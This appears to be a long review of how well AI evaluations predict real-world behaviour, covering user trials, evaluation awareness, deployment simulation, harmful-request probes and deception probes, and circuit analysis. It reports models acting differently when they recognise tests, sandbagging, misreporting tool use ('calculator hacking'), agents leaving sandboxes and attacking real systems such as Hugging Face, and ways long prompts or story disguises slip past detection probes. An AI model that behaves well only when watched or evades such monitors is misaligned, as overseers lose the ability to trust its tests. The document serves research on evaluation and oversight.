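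The trial is strong evidence against using the models' own scores to predict how much they will help the public. It is much weaker evidence against the claim that they can recognise a condition from a full description, because they did so. It tested only three models, so it provides little evidence about whether their ranking changes with users. All three date from 2024, and newer models may be better at asking for missing facts. Showing this would require real participants, because Bean, Payne and colleagues found that conversations with simulated patients did not predict the failures that occurred with real participants.

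### Beginners in a laboratory

Developers who worry that a model could help someone make a biological weapon want to know whether it makes beginners better at laboratory work. Models do well on written biology tests, including tests of how to fix a failed experiment. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong et al., 2026) tested whether this knowledge helps people in the laboratory. The study randomly divided 153 novices into two groups, one that could use language models and one that had only the internet. Both groups attempted tasks that resemble the steps of producing a virus from its genetic material.

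The main outcome was whether a participant completed the whole workflow. Four people (5.2%) did so in the group with models, compared with five (6.6%) in the group without them. The workflow was so hard that almost everyone failed, and with so few successes the trial couldn't reveal a moderate benefit from the models.

On the individual tasks, the group with models succeeded more often in four of the five, but none of the differences was statistically significant. The largest difference was in growing cells, where 68.8% succeeded with models and 55.3% without. Combining the tasks, Hong and colleagues estimated that models made success about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range of 0.74 to 2.62, so models may have made success less likely.

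The trial couldn't compare models working alone with people using them, because the models couldn't do the lab work themselves. The task also differed from those in written tests. A model might describe every step correctly to someone who then contaminates the cells. The written tests may therefore still have measured accurately what models know, but the result shows that a high score on them is not enough to establish that beginners will succeed, which is the conclusion that matters for safety. The trial ran in the summer of 2025, so that conclusion applies only to the models of the time and to people with as little practice in using them.

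### Experienced programmers

Software development should be a more favourable case, because models can do much of the work themselves and the users are experts. In early 2025, METR ran a randomised trial with 16 experienced developers working on large open-source projects they knew well. The developers listed 246 real tasks, such as fixing bugs and adding features, and METR randomly allowed or barred AI tools for each task. Most developers used the code editor Cursor with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet.

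Tasks took 19% longer when the developers could use AI. Before the trial, they had expected it to reduce their time by 24%, and afterwards they still believed it had made them 20% faster.

METR began a second trial later in 2025 and reported on it in February 2026. For developers who had taken part in the first trial, it estimated that AI now reduced task time by 18%, with a confidence interval from a 38% reduction to a 9% increase. For new recruits, it estimated a 4% reduction, with an interval from a 15% reduction to a 9% increase. METR warned that these figures probably understate the benefit. Some developers declined to take part because they no longer wanted to work without AI. Others held back tasks they didn't want to do without it, which are likely to be the tasks where it helps most.

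These trials measured time, while most programming benchmarks measure whether a program passes a set of tests. A model that can write a correct program in a few minutes may still slow down an expert who has to explain the task, wait for the answer, read it and fit it into the rest of the project. The first trial shows that neither benchmark scores nor the users' own impressions were a reliable guide to productivity, but it doesn't show that the benchmarks exaggerated the models' ability to write programs that pass tests. The later figures suggest a benefit, but they come from different tools, more practised users and a group of tasks that the developers had partly selected, so it's hard to say how much of the change is due to better models.

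### Poor use of a real capability

Defenders of testing models alone can reply that a weak result with users may reflect poor use of a capability the model has. Harding and Sharadin separate what a model can do from what a person can do with it, and the medical trial fits this distinction well. The models recognised most of the conditions when given the full description, and many participants passed over a correct suggestion. If a patient ignored a doctor's advice, we wouldn't conclude that the doctor can't diagnose appendicitis.

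Researchers could test this reply with Firestone's method of removing a suspected obstacle. If people leave out facts, a scaffold could make the model prompt for them, as the second of the two medical products does. If people overlook the right suggestion, the model could list the most likely condition first and explain what would rule it out. Researchers could also train some participants to use the model. If results with these changes came close to what the model achieves alone, poor use would be a good explanation. But the experiment with 180 transcripts suggests that an instruction that works for one model may do nothing for another, so success with one product wouldn't settle the question for the others.

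The comparison with a doctor also weakens the reply. Patients leave out important facts when they talk to doctors too, and a doctor who could diagnose only from a complete written case would lack the important skill of asking for what is missing. Some of what looks like poor use may therefore be a weakness of the model that didn't show up in the test because the test supplied every fact. In that case, the bare test was a good measure of a narrower capability than people thought.

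How much it matters that an expert could get better answers from a model depends on the decision. A hospital that wants to offer the model to its patients has to plan for how patients, not experts, will use it. A developer deciding whether to publish the model's weights should take little reassurance from a weak result with beginners, because whoever copies the weights may be more skilled.

None of the three groups of trials compared enough models to show whether tests pick out the right model for users. Showing this would take a trial that randomly assigned people to perhaps ten models with known scores, then compared the models' ranking on the tests with their ranking by users' results.

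## Tests that the model recognises as tests

ARC Prize's Standard scaffold lowered Astra's scores by withholding the model's earlier reasoning, which it needed. A test can also change a model's behaviour without withholding anything. The input often contains clues about its origin, such as exam-style wording, and a model may have learned to respond differently when the clues point to a test than when they point to a real user. In terms of B = f(M, S, C), B depends partly on the model's own estimate of S and C.

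A developer could copy a product's tools, memory and instructions exactly and still get a misleading result because one detail let the model recognise the test. Averaging results over more settings wouldn't solve the problem if the model recognises every setting as a test, because the results may all share the same bias.

Researchers call the ability to recognise a test *evaluation awareness*, without implying that models are conscious. *Disentangling Verbalized Evaluation Awareness and Refusal through Neuron-Level Intervention* (2026) distinguishes between recognising a test, saying so, and changing behaviour because of it. A model may recognise a test without mentioning it, or mention it and still behave as it would with a real user.

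### How well models recognise tests

The most direct method is to show a model a transcript and ask whether it comes from a test. Researchers usually report the result as an AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen test transcript gets a higher score than a randomly chosen transcript from real use. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. Needham and colleagues made the first systematic measurement in 2025, with 1,000 transcripts from 61 sources. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) reports that the nine models in the Needham study reached up to 0.83 overall and up to 0.95 on transcripts of agents.

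Li and colleagues then tested 12 models on 746 newer transcripts. For each model, they chose up to five of 20 questions that best brought out its ability to tell the two kinds apart. The AUROC ranged from 0.76 to 0.89, and Claude Opus 4.6 scored highest. The newest models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google each did better than the same company's other models.

These figures depend on which question researchers ask. GPT-5.4 classed at most 5% of the transcripts from two benchmarks of practical work as tests when asked about the motivation behind them, but more than 89% when asked about their origin. Both answers are reasonable, since a benchmark can consist of practical tasks. The source of the real conversations also matters, because every model was more likely to accept a transcript as real if Claude had written the replies. Li and colleagues treat their results as an upper bound on what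 models notice without being asked, provided that the models answer honestly.

Many tests are easy for a model to recognise. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (2026), Williams, Sheahan and colleagues at OpenAI had GPT-5.2 classify its own transcripts. In every group of traditional tests, it labelled at least 98.9% of runs as tests, compared with 5.38% of conversations with real users. In its reasoning, it mostly cited obvious formatting cues, such as exam-style questions or a request for a file called "solution.py". *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026) also attributes much of the apparent recognition to format. Detection that worked on chat transcripts largely failed after the researchers transplanted the format, with a best AUROC of 0.622. A test can still be misleading if the model reacts only to format, but testers could fix that more easily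 by changing the format.

Researchers can also search a model's written reasoning for remarks such as "this appears to be a test". This gives a lower bound on how often the model recognises tests, because it may recognise one without saying so in its reasoning. Li and colleagues report that Claude 3.7 Sonnet reasoned about being tested in up to a third of one set of runs, and that the rate for Claude Sonnet 4.5 rose from 20% to 80% over its training. *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues Are Delivered* (2026) reports much lower rates for most models, with 11 of 15 staying below 5% in every condition.

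Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, compared what six open-weight models wrote about being tested with the models' internal activity. A simple probe of that activity separated test prompts from real users' messages in all six, with an AUROC above 0.7 at the best layer. At least 93.9% of each model's answers showed no sign of awareness, and the probe's score for a prompt hardly predicted whether the model would mention a test. The models may have recognised the tests without saying so, or the probe may have detected a difference in style, since the test prompts came from a benchmark of honesty and the others from ordinary chats.

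### Whether recognition changes behaviour

Recognition makes a test misleading only if it changes how the model behaves. Suppose a model misbehaves in 0.1% of the conversations it takes for tests and in 2% of the others. If it recognises 95% of tests, the testers will measure a rate of 0.95 × 0.1% + 0.05 × 2%, or about 0.2%. If it also mistakes 5% of real conversations for tests, the rate in use will be 0.05 × 0.1% + 0.95 × 2%, or about 1.9%, nearly ten times as high. If the model misbehaved equally often whether or not it thought it was being tested, the two rates would be the same however well it recognised tests.

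Much of the evidence that recognising a test changes a model's behaviour is correlational. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) cites a finding that models often behave more safely when they mention being tested. Recognition might cause the safer behaviour, but a blatantly harmful request could also be both easy to recognise as a test and easy to refuse.

In a September 2025 study by OpenAI and Apollo Research, which tests models for deceptive behaviour, the rate of evaluation awareness reportedly rose from 2% to 20.6% during one experimental training run. The rise alone does not show that awareness affects behaviour, because training changes many things at once. But the researchers also added or removed remarks about being tested in the models' reasoning, and *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* reports that this changed how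 often the models acted covertly. The study found that awareness made covert actions rarer and its absence made them more common. This is causal evidence, though a remark that researchers insert may affect a model differently from one it produces itself.

Other researchers have changed models' activations, a method called steering. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* reports that steering an 8-billion-parameter Llama model along a direction associated with tests shifted the success rate of harmful requests by 7.5 percentage points. Random directions had no such effect. Anthropic suppressed Claude Opus 4.6's representations of being tested. In a passage that thezvi quotes in *Claude Opus 4.6*, the company reports that this made the model modestly more willing to cooperate with misuse and harmful instructions, with little effect on other measures.

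Anthropic gives two possible explanations. Opus 4.6 may behave worse with real users than its tests suggest. Or checking whether it is being tested may be part of how the model detects bad intentions, in which case it would also check in real use and the tests would be a fair guide to its behaviour. Suppressing the representation would change the test results in the same way under either explanation, so this experiment can't distinguish between them.

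The effect can also go in the other direction. *Not All Eval-Awareness Is Equal: Capabilities Framing Predicts Compliance* (2026) argues that the consequences of awareness depend on how the model frames the test. A model that takes a harmful request for a test of its skill might answer it, while one that takes it for a test of its conduct might refuse. A single overall rate of awareness would not show which kind of test the model thought it was taking.

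Anthropic's recent system cards, the reports it publishes with new models, describe a growing problem. Anthropic found that Claude Sonnet 5 mentioned being tested significantly more often than earlier models did, and its card for Mythos 5 describes awareness that is "significant, and not always verbalized". According to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026), Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, released in November 2026, said they suspected a test more often than any other recent Claude model. Anthropic acknowledged that this makes their behaviour in real use harder to predict. Heidari and colleagues cite similar observations in reports from Google and OpenAI. They also describe an outside evaluator that declined to assess a model's alignment because the model mentioned being tested too often for the results to be reliable.

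### Traits, capabilities and deliberate underperformance

Recognising a test doesn't give a model the knowledge to solve the problems in it. In Harding and Sharadin's terms, recognition can change whether a model tries to do something, but it has less influence on whether the model succeeds when it tries. Recognition is therefore more likely to distort measures of traits than measures of capabilities, because a trait is largely a matter of what the model tries to do. If a model writes a correct proof in a test, it can write such proofs whether or not it recognised the test, but a model that refuses to deceive anyone in a test may refuse only in tests.

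A low capability score is less reliable if the model has reason to underperform, for instance because training has led it to avoid results that would make its developer restrict it. A high score can also mislead if the model recognises the benchmark and uses that knowledge to cheat, which is one reason METR gave three time horizons for the same model. Li and colleagues point out that a model might behave badly in a test because it has detected that it is in a simulation, where its actions have no consequences. The test would then exaggerate the danger.

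Results for Mythos 5.2 show that an improvement can be hard to interpret. Anthropic gave the model more than 1,800 tasks in a deliberately weakened sandbox, an enclosed environment meant to keep it away from other systems. Most of the tasks could be solved only by escaping. Help Net Security reports that Mythos 5.2 used files or credentials from outside the sandbox in 3.1% of the tasks, compared with 39% for Mythos 5. Its training may have made it respect such limits, but it also suspects more often that it is being tested, and the two figures don't distinguish between these explanations.

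Psychologists worry that participants will guess an experiment's purpose, and economists have a similar worry about surveys that ask people how much they would pay for cleaner water. People may answer carelessly if they don't believe the survey will affect policy. In *Validity Without Ground Truth*, Alexander and Kling (2026) suggest telling a model that someone will act on its advice and checking whether the advice changes. They haven't run this experiment, and its result would depend on whether the model believed what it was told.

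### Tests built from real usage

One remedy is to build tests from real users' conversations. Williams and colleagues took conversations with an earlier OpenAI model, removed identifying information, and cut each one off after a message from the user. The new model then wrote the next reply, and an automated grader checked it for 20 kinds of misbehaviour. The researchers used the share of bad replies to forecast the rate after release. After OpenAI released the model, they graded its real conversations the same way and compared the two rates. They analysed about 1.3 million conversations from four releases.

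The simulated conversations looked much more like real use, with rates on three measures of awareness within a factor of 2.6 of those in real conversations. When the rate of a misbehaviour changed by a factor of at least 1.5 between models, the method correctly predicted the direction of the change 84% of the time. In the categories where it could be compared with OpenAI's usual set of difficult prompts, the method was right 92% of the time, versus 54% for the difficult prompts.

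For GPT-5.4, however, the method did no better overall than assuming that every rate would stay the same as for the previous model. It did better mainly where rates had changed a lot. The researchers fixed these forecasts before they looked at the real rates, but they had updated the method after the model's release, so the forecasts weren't quite made in advance.

The largest error concerned "calculator hacking", in which the model does arithmetic with its web browser tool while acting as if it had run a search. The forecast was 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, and the real rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high. To find the cause, Williams and colleagues had GPT-5.4 rewrite replies in its own recent conversations. The model and the conversations were then the same as in the product, but the rates still differed, so the error came mostly from the scaffold. They suspect that the simulation generated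 replies with slightly different software from the product's. They estimate that without such differences, the largest remaining error would have been a factor of about 2.5. A test that looks real to the model can therefore still give a wrong forecast because of an ordinary difference in the scaffold.

Agents are harder to simulate, because their tools read and change files, websites and databases, and a developer can't safely let an untested model act on live systems. Williams and colleagues used another model to imitate the tools' responses. A third model, asked to pick the real run from a pair of one real and one simulated, chose the simulated run only 11.6% of the time when the imitating model had no further resources. When the imitating model had the original run, the code as it stood at the time, past tool responses and read-only access to network services, the figure rose to 49.5%,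 close to the 50% expected from guessing.

The method has other limits. A failure that occurs once in 10 million conversations will probably not turn up in a million simulated ones, and the most serious misbehaviour may be that rare. Testing for it usually requires invented scenarios, which models are more likely to recognise as tests. Old conversations also can't show how people will use features introduced later. Outside researchers have no access to companies' records. When Williams and colleagues used a public collection of chats from 2023 and 2024 instead, the average error rose from a factor of 1.75 to 2.44.

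### Tests with real consequences

A test is also a setting, with its own software, goals and sometimes a connection to the outside world. In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking part in a test of hacking skills broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. METR, which investigated, reported in August that about 700 of some 1,200 agents had joined the attack, apparently mainly to find out how the test's scoring program worked. Anthropic disclosed incidents in its own cybersecurity tests in July and September. Its report *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) adds less severe cases in which Claude acted in unintended ways on real websites, including some run by US government agencies. Anthropic says the cases it has found so far had minimal impact.

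These events contradict the assumption that C₀, the context of a bare test, has no consequences for anyone. They also make mistakes about the setting more dangerous, because an agent that believes a real system is part of a simulation might do things to it that it would avoid in ordinary use. Nothing reported here establishes that the agents made this mistake, but models do sometimes mistake real use for a test, as GPT-5.2 did in 5.38% of real conversations.

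The incidents are poor evidence of how often such behaviour would occur in a product, because OpenAI had switched off its model's cybersecurity safeguards for the test and the agents were pursuing a narrow goal that few customers would set. But the incidents are good evidence that the models will sometimes do such things in some settings, and the actions were real whatever the agents believed about them. In its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, Anthropic rates the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment as "low rather than very low", and gives the incidents as the reason for its greater uncertainty.

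## Whether probes and circuits carry over to other contexts

A model's answers can change when it recognises a test, which is one reason to study its internal activity as well. But that activity also depends on the text the model is processing, so a probe fitted on one collection of texts may not work as well on others. Google DeepMind encountered this problem when it built probes for its Gemini models to detect requests for help with cyberattacks.

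### Short attacks in long prompts

Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026), in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, describe the work. Their simplest probe gives every token in the prompt a score and takes the average:

score = (1/n) · Σⱼ w · hⱼ

Here n is the number of tokens, hⱼ stands for the activations for token j, and w for the probe's weights.

Suppose the probe flags a prompt as an attack when the average score of its tokens is above 0. A prompt contains a harmful request of ten tokens that score +5 each, along with twenty harmless tokens that score −1 each. The average is (50 − 20)/30 = +1, so the probe detects the attack. If someone pastes the same request into a large file of code with 9,990 harmless tokens, the average is (50 − 9,990)/10,000, or about −0.99, and the probe misses it. The harmful tokens still score +5 each, but there are too few of them to raise the average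 above 0.

An obvious fix is to use the highest token score instead of the average, which gives +5 for both prompts and would do so at any prompt length. But a single high-scoring harmless token can then flag a whole prompt, so false alarms become more likely as prompts get longer. If one harmless token in 100,000 scored above the threshold at random, the probe would flag about 0.03% of harmless prompts with 30 tokens but nearly all of those with 900,000.

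For most of their later experiments, Kramár and colleagues chose a compromise probe that averages the scores in each group of ten consecutive tokens and uses the highest average. With a plain average, ten harmful tokens in a row at +5 each would still give +5, while one stray token at +5 among nine at −1 would give only −0.4. The actual probe uses a weighted average, with weights learned during fitting.

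They fitted the probes on short prompts and on conversations with several turns, then tested them on other inputs too. To make long attacks, they inserted harmful requests into large amounts of code from GitHub. The harmless long prompts averaged more than 900,000 tokens. They also tried known jailbreaks, which are tricks for getting round a model's safety training, and had Gemini 2.5 Pro disguise attacks as part of a story. These are the error rates of three probes, and of Gemini 2.5 Flash when asked to judge the prompts itself:

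| | Average | Highest average of ten tokens | Highest token scores | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Attacks missed* | | | | |
| Short attacks | 13.7% | 8.6% | 8.4% | 8.6% |
| Long attacks | 99.1% | 3.0% | 0.0% | 6.1% |
| Attacks over several turns | 63.3% | 26.3% | 2.7% | 13.5% |
| Known jailbreaks | 70.5% | 2.4% | 0.8% | 8.7% |
| Attacks disguised as stories | 47.6% | 42.5% | 3.9% | 20.7% |
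| *Harmless inputs flagged* | | | | |
| Long coding prompts | 0.5% | 1.2% | 44.0% | 0.7% |
| Conversations about security | 8.2% | 11.5% | 70.5% | 19.7% |

The averaging probe missed nearly every long attack. The probe that used the highest token scores found them all, but it also flagged 44% of harmless long prompts, which would make it useless in a product where almost all prompts are harmless. The compromise probe worked well on long prompts but missed about a quarter of the attacks that developed over several turns and over 40% of those disguised as stories.

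The averaging probe missed long attacks because averaging over the whole prompt hid harmful tokens that the weights could still pick out. Kramár and colleagues also trained a probe in the same way but combined its token scores differently. They kept a running average in which the newest token counted for half, and used the highest value it reached. With this change, the probe missed only 1.7% of the long attacks, but it flagged 75% of the harmless conversations about security.

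More training data can also help. An attention probe, which learns how much weight to give each token, missed 87.9% of long attacks when trained only on shorter inputs and 1.3% when trained on long ones too. But the long inputs made training 22 times as expensive, so Kramár and colleagues looked for a design that didn't need them.

Google now uses probes in public versions of Gemini to detect this kind of misuse, and Kramár and colleagues say their findings informed that work. They recommend using a probe for the clear cases and passing the uncertain ones to a language model. When their chosen probe passed 8% of cases to Gemini 2.5 Flash, the combination made fewer errors than either did alone, although the margins of uncertainty were wide. They also report that their methods did not significantly reduce the success of attackers who adapt to the defence.

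### Deception in unfamiliar styles and situations

An attack on a computer system is usually visible in the text of a request, but a lie may look just like an honest answer, so researchers hope to use a model's activations to tell them apart. They usually report how well this works as an AUROC, which here is the chance that a deceptive answer scores higher than an honest one. Guessing gives 0.5.

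Deception probes often score above 0.96 on new examples similar to those used to fit them. In *Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs*, Kumar (2026) tested what happens when the examples change. Kumar instructed four Gemma 3 models, with 1 to 27 billion parameters, to answer factual questions either honestly or falsely. A probe of the activations at the end of each answer reached an AUROC of at least 0.998 for every model.

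Kumar then tried eight styles, including those of a pirate, a child and a formal academic. The probes became much less accurate, and those for the largest model did no better than guessing. But when he added examples in four of the styles to the training data, the probes worked on the other four, with an average AUROC of 0.979 for the 4-billion-parameter model and 0.983 for the largest. He tried this on only those two models.

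Bajwa and Poesio (2026), in *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models*, found a similar contrast without changing the training data. They fitted five probes on Llama-3.1-8B, using true statements that followed an instruction to be either honest or deceptive. They cut off the last five words of each statement, so the model could still have completed it truthfully or falsely. The text they probed was identical under both instructions.

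Bajwa and Poesio then tested the probes on two other datasets. In AI Liar, much as in the training data, the same answer is honest or deceptive depending on how the situation is described. The best probe reached an AUROC of 0.992. In Roleplaying, the situation stays the same and the answer changes. The best probe reached only 0.706 there. They suggest that the difference in format explains the gap. The model's size may matter too, since a similar probe on a 70-billion-parameter model had scored 0.964 on Roleplaying in earlier work. The AI Liar figure is less certain because that dataset has only 54 examples.

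A probe with a high AUROC can still fail as an alarm. Suppose deceptive answers score between +1 and +3, honest ones score between −3 and −1, and the alarm sounds above 0. If every score falls by 4 in a new setting, the deceptive answers still score higher than the honest ones, so the AUROC is still 1. But the deceptive answers now score between −3 and −1, so the alarm never sounds. AUROC measures only the order of the scores, so anyone using a probe in a product also has to check that the threshold carries over.

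### Why a probe fails in a new context

A probe that worked on one set of texts may fail on another for at least three reasons. The probe may have learned to detect something that accompanied the concept in the training texts but not in the new ones. The model may encode the concept differently in the new context. Or the model may not be in the state the researcher expects. For example, if it gives a false answer because it lacks the correct information, a deception probe that doesn't activate is working correctly.

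Training new probes can help to tell these explanations apart:

| Explanation | Would a probe trained in the new context work? | Would a probe trained on a wider range of other contexts work? |
|---|---|---|
| The probe learned a narrow correlate | Yes | Yes |
| The model encodes the concept differently | Yes | Not reliably |
| The model is not in that state | No | No |

When a probe is trained in the new context, success is less informative than failure, because the probe may have learned only another correlate. The explanations can also apply together.

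Kumar's results with different styles favour the explanation that the probes had learned a narrow correlate. Training on a wider range of styles was enough to make the probes work in styles absent from training, so a signal distinguishing the two kinds of answer must have remained readable across styles. This agrees with the earlier estimate that adding prompt wrappers makes a probe measurement far more reliable than adding test items does.

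In *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection*, Yoo and Skapars (2026) trained a probe on Llama-3.1-8B's activations for the Roleplaying dataset and tested it on three other deception datasets. It reached AUROCs of 0.706 and 0.874 on two datasets about insider trading, and 0.606 on one about sandbagging, where a model deliberately underperforms. They then reduced the activations to 100 principal components, the combinations that capture the most variation in the training examples. Using these same components, probes trained on each of the new datasets reached AUROCs between 0.869 and 0.950.

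The information was therefore available in all three cases, but the original probe hadn't learned to use it. Yoo and Skapars then found that with 8 to 15 selected components, a probe trained only on Roleplaying did nearly as well as the probes trained on the new data. For sandbagging, its AUROC rose to 0.832. However, they chose the components using labelled examples of the new deception, so this shows only that a transferable signal exists. A developer without such examples wouldn't know which components to keep.

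Yoo and Skapars also tried choosing components without examples from the new data. They used a language model to describe what each component seemed to distinguish and judge whether the distinction would apply elsewhere. This raised the AUROC from 0.706 to 0.881 on one insider-trading set but only from 0.606 to 0.662 on sandbagging. The method worked worst on the data they considered most unlike the training data, where a developer would need it most.

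It is still unclear what the narrow correlate is. One candidate was the model's uncertainty about its next word, but Kumar found that removing its influence changed the AUROC by at most 0.004. Another is the instruction to lie. In 29 to 41% of the examples labelled deceptive, the model had been told to lie but answered correctly. The probes scored these examples as highly as successful lies. They may have detected an intention to deceive, as Kumar points out, or only that the prompt asked for deception. Either way, a company using such a probe to find false answers would get many false alarms.

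Kumar's probes also transferred badly between kinds of deception. For the largest model, the probe trained on instructed lies had an AUROC of 0.147 on answers that contradicted what the model appeared to believe. This is well below chance, since the probe gave the honest answer a higher deception score about 85% of the time. Kumar concludes that larger models encode different kinds of deception in increasingly separate ways. This is possible, but Yoo and Skapars show that a probe can fail to transfer even when a transferable signal is present. To decide between the explanations, someone could train a probe on several kinds of deception and test it on another, as Kumar did with styles.

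He also rejects the idea that deception lies along a single direction in the activations, because a probe restricted to the first principal component reached only 0.609 to 0.804. That test doesn't support his conclusion, because an ordinary linear probe also uses a single direction, given by its weights w, and his reached 0.998 or more on the same kind of data. The direction that best separates lies from honest answers differs from the one along which activations vary most.

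### Changes during a conversation

There is better evidence for a change in encoding from experiments on what a model represents as true. Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, fitted a probe on Gemma 3's activations for yes-or-no questions, such as whether sound can travel through the vacuum of space. They supplied both possible answers to each question and recorded the activations at the word "Yes" or "No". They then summarised the result as

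margin = Σ [φ(q, correct answer) − φ(q, wrong answer)]

where φ is the probe's score and the sum covers all the questions q. If the correct answer to a single question scores +2 and the wrong one −1, the margin is 3. If the two scores change places, it is −3.

Lampinen and colleagues first told the model that it was "opposite day" and gave it a few examples of reversed answers. The margin became negative, meaning the probe scored false answers higher than true ones. Perhaps it had always detected the answer the model was supposed to give, rather than the true one. The researchers therefore trained another probe on data that included opposite-day examples, requiring it to score the true answer higher whether or not the model was supposed to reverse it.

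This stricter probe also failed in some conversations. In one, a model talked about whether it was conscious. The margin stayed roughly the same for general science questions but reversed for questions about the conversation's topic, such as "Do you experience qualia?" (subjective experiences). The margin also reversed in a conversation where a model talked about the spiritual power of chakras and eventually described itself as a god. In a third, two models argued about whether they were conscious, and the margin swung back and forth as each side spoke.

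Most of these conversations were scripts that Gemma hadn't written. But Lampinen and colleagues got much the same result when they had a similar conversation about consciousness with Gemma itself, which makes it less likely that the reversals occurred only because the model was processing someone else's words. A science-fiction story had a much weaker effect when the prompt presented it clearly as a story.

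A general loss of information about truth would not easily explain these results, because the same probe still worked on unrelated questions. Lampinen and colleagues suggest that the model may be playing a role that the conversation calls for. If so, the encoding may not have changed. The probe may always have detected what is true *for the speaker the model is playing*, a narrow correlate that matches the truth in ordinary conversations but not when the speaker claims to be a god.

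In either case, a developer can't assume that a high score on this probe always means an answer is true, or that changing the activations will always have the same effect. Lampinen and colleagues found that adding the same direction to the activations could have very different effects at different points in a conversation. The same concern applies to internal features that researchers link to personality.

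The explanation that the model is not in the expected state has less direct support. It can't easily account for Yoo and Skapars's three datasets, since probes trained on the new examples could separate the two kinds of answer. But Kumar points out that all existing benchmarks for deception probes, including his own, use instructions to make the model deceive. A model that lies to achieve a goal of its own may be in a different state, in which case a probe's success on instructed lies would be weak evidence that it could detect uninstructed ones.

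### How activation patching works

A probe shows that information is present in a model's activations, but not that the model uses it. To find out which parts of a model produce a behaviour, researchers intervene in its calculations. Much of this work concerns *indirect object identification*, where a model has to complete a sentence such as "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave a drink to" with the right name, here "Mary". GPT-2 small, an early language model, gets about 80% of such sentences right, according to *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026).

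The usual method, activation patching, involves three runs of the model:

1. In the clean run, the model processes the original sentence, and the researcher saves its activations.
2. In the corrupted run, it processes a changed sentence that no longer points to the same answer. For instance, Mary might now be the one who gives the drink.
3. In the patched run, it processes the changed sentence again, but the researcher replaces the activations of one component with those from the clean run.

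Suppose the model's score for "Mary" is 3 points higher than its score for "John" in the clean run and 3 points lower in the corrupted run. If patching one component into the corrupted run puts "Mary" 1.5 points ahead, the patch has restored 4.5 of the 6 points, or 75% of the difference. The researcher can also put corrupted activations into the clean run to see whether the model still succeeds without the component's normal contribution.

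Many of the important components in this task are attention heads, which move information between tokens. The researchers who introduced the task found "name-mover" heads that help produce the right name and others that suppress the wrong one. Automated methods repeat such tests on the connections between components and discard those that make little difference, and what remains is the circuit.

A circuit found by patching depends on how the input sentence is changed, even before anyone tries to apply the circuit elsewhere. Sheng and Fu (2026), in *Circuit Claims Depend on What Is Extracted and How It Is Compared*, note that swapping the two names in a sentence can make different heads seem necessary than altering the sentence's structure does.

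### Different circuits for the same task

If researchers find different circuits when they change the inputs, they may conclude that the model solves the task in different ways. Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, tested this conclusion on a simple copying task. The model reads a random sequence of words in which a short passage appears twice, and must predict the word that followed the passage the first time. For example, after "A B C D … A B C", the answer is "D".

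They divided words into four bands according to how common they were in the models' training data. A fifth condition mixed the bands in proportion to their frequency. They tested five Pythia models, with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters, and extracted three circuits for each model in each condition, 75 in total.

The circuits looked different across word-frequency bands. The researchers measured the overlap between two circuits by dividing the number of connections in both by the number in either. In the largest model, the overlap averaged 0.366 for circuits from different bands and only 0.385 for circuits from the same band, so most of the variation came from repeating the extraction with new examples, not from word frequency. Some difference between bands remained in every model.

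Bayat Makou and colleagues then tested whether the differences mattered. They took the connections that appeared in all five conditions and added those found for only one band. The average improvement on other bands was 81 to 97% of the improvement on the band the added connections came from. Connections specialised for rare words should have helped much more with rare words than with common ones. Replacing internal activations for one band with those for another also gave no reliable sign of separate mechanisms.

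The connections common to all five conditions recovered only 14 to 71% of the full circuits' accuracy. But a larger core of connections shared by most of the bands recovered at least 99% in every model except the smallest. The smallest model was also poor at the task itself, with only 30% accuracy on the band with the rarest words. A second task, making a verb agree with its subject, gave similar results on a smaller set of tests.

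To check that the circuit method could detect separate mechanisms where they existed, Bayat Makou and colleagues trained small models on a task with two rules. The model had to copy a word from the prompt when given one cue, and ignore the prompt and use a memorised pairing when given the other. Direct tests confirmed that six of the trained models used different components for the two rules. In these models, the circuit method detected the difference both in the circuits' connections and in what the circuits could do.

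This makes the main result more convincing, but the tests could have missed a small specialised advantage, of roughly one to three percentage points depending on the model. They also compared connections between whole components, so two mechanisms might have used different features inside the same component. And copying is a simple skill with a fixed rule, so it may be more likely than most skills to use the same mechanism everywhere.

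### Cases where the input seems to matter

Other work on indirect object identification found circuits that vary with the prompt. *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models* (2026) traced circuits for individual prompts instead of averaging over the whole task, using 3,000 prompts built from 15 sentence templates and two name orders. According to Bayat Makou and colleagues, these circuits fell into families that matched the types of prompt, in GPT-2 small and two other models. The same name-mover head could also receive quite different internal signals in different templates while keeping its general role.

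Bayat Makou and colleagues cite uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso (2024), who found that the original circuit for the task can fail systematically on ordinary inputs. A circuit that reproduces the model's average behaviour may therefore be wrong about a particular kind of sentence. Averaging over inputs hides such failures, just as averaging over tokens hides a short attack in a long prompt.

A circuit that fails on ordinary sentences that the full model handles correctly leaves out something the model uses. But circuits that differ between templates may still do the same thing, as in the copying task. Checking this would require running each template's circuit on the other templates. According to Bayat Makou and colleagues, the work on prompt-specific circuits did not include this test.

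In arithmetic, differences between circuits do seem to go with differences in performance. In *Circuit Stability Characterizes Language Model Generalization*, Sun (2025) studied how Gemma-2-2b adds two numbers with one to eight digits each, which gives 64 types of problem. For each type, Sun ranked the model's connections by how much worse it did when each one was removed, then compared the rankings.

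The problems formed about five groups at the level of similarity he chose. Those with a longer first number fell into one group, for example, and those with a longer second number into another. The model did better when the longer number came first, in some cases by more than 20 percentage points. A model that used one general method for addition should do equally well in either order. Someone who tested it only on sums with a longer first number would overestimate how well it adds.

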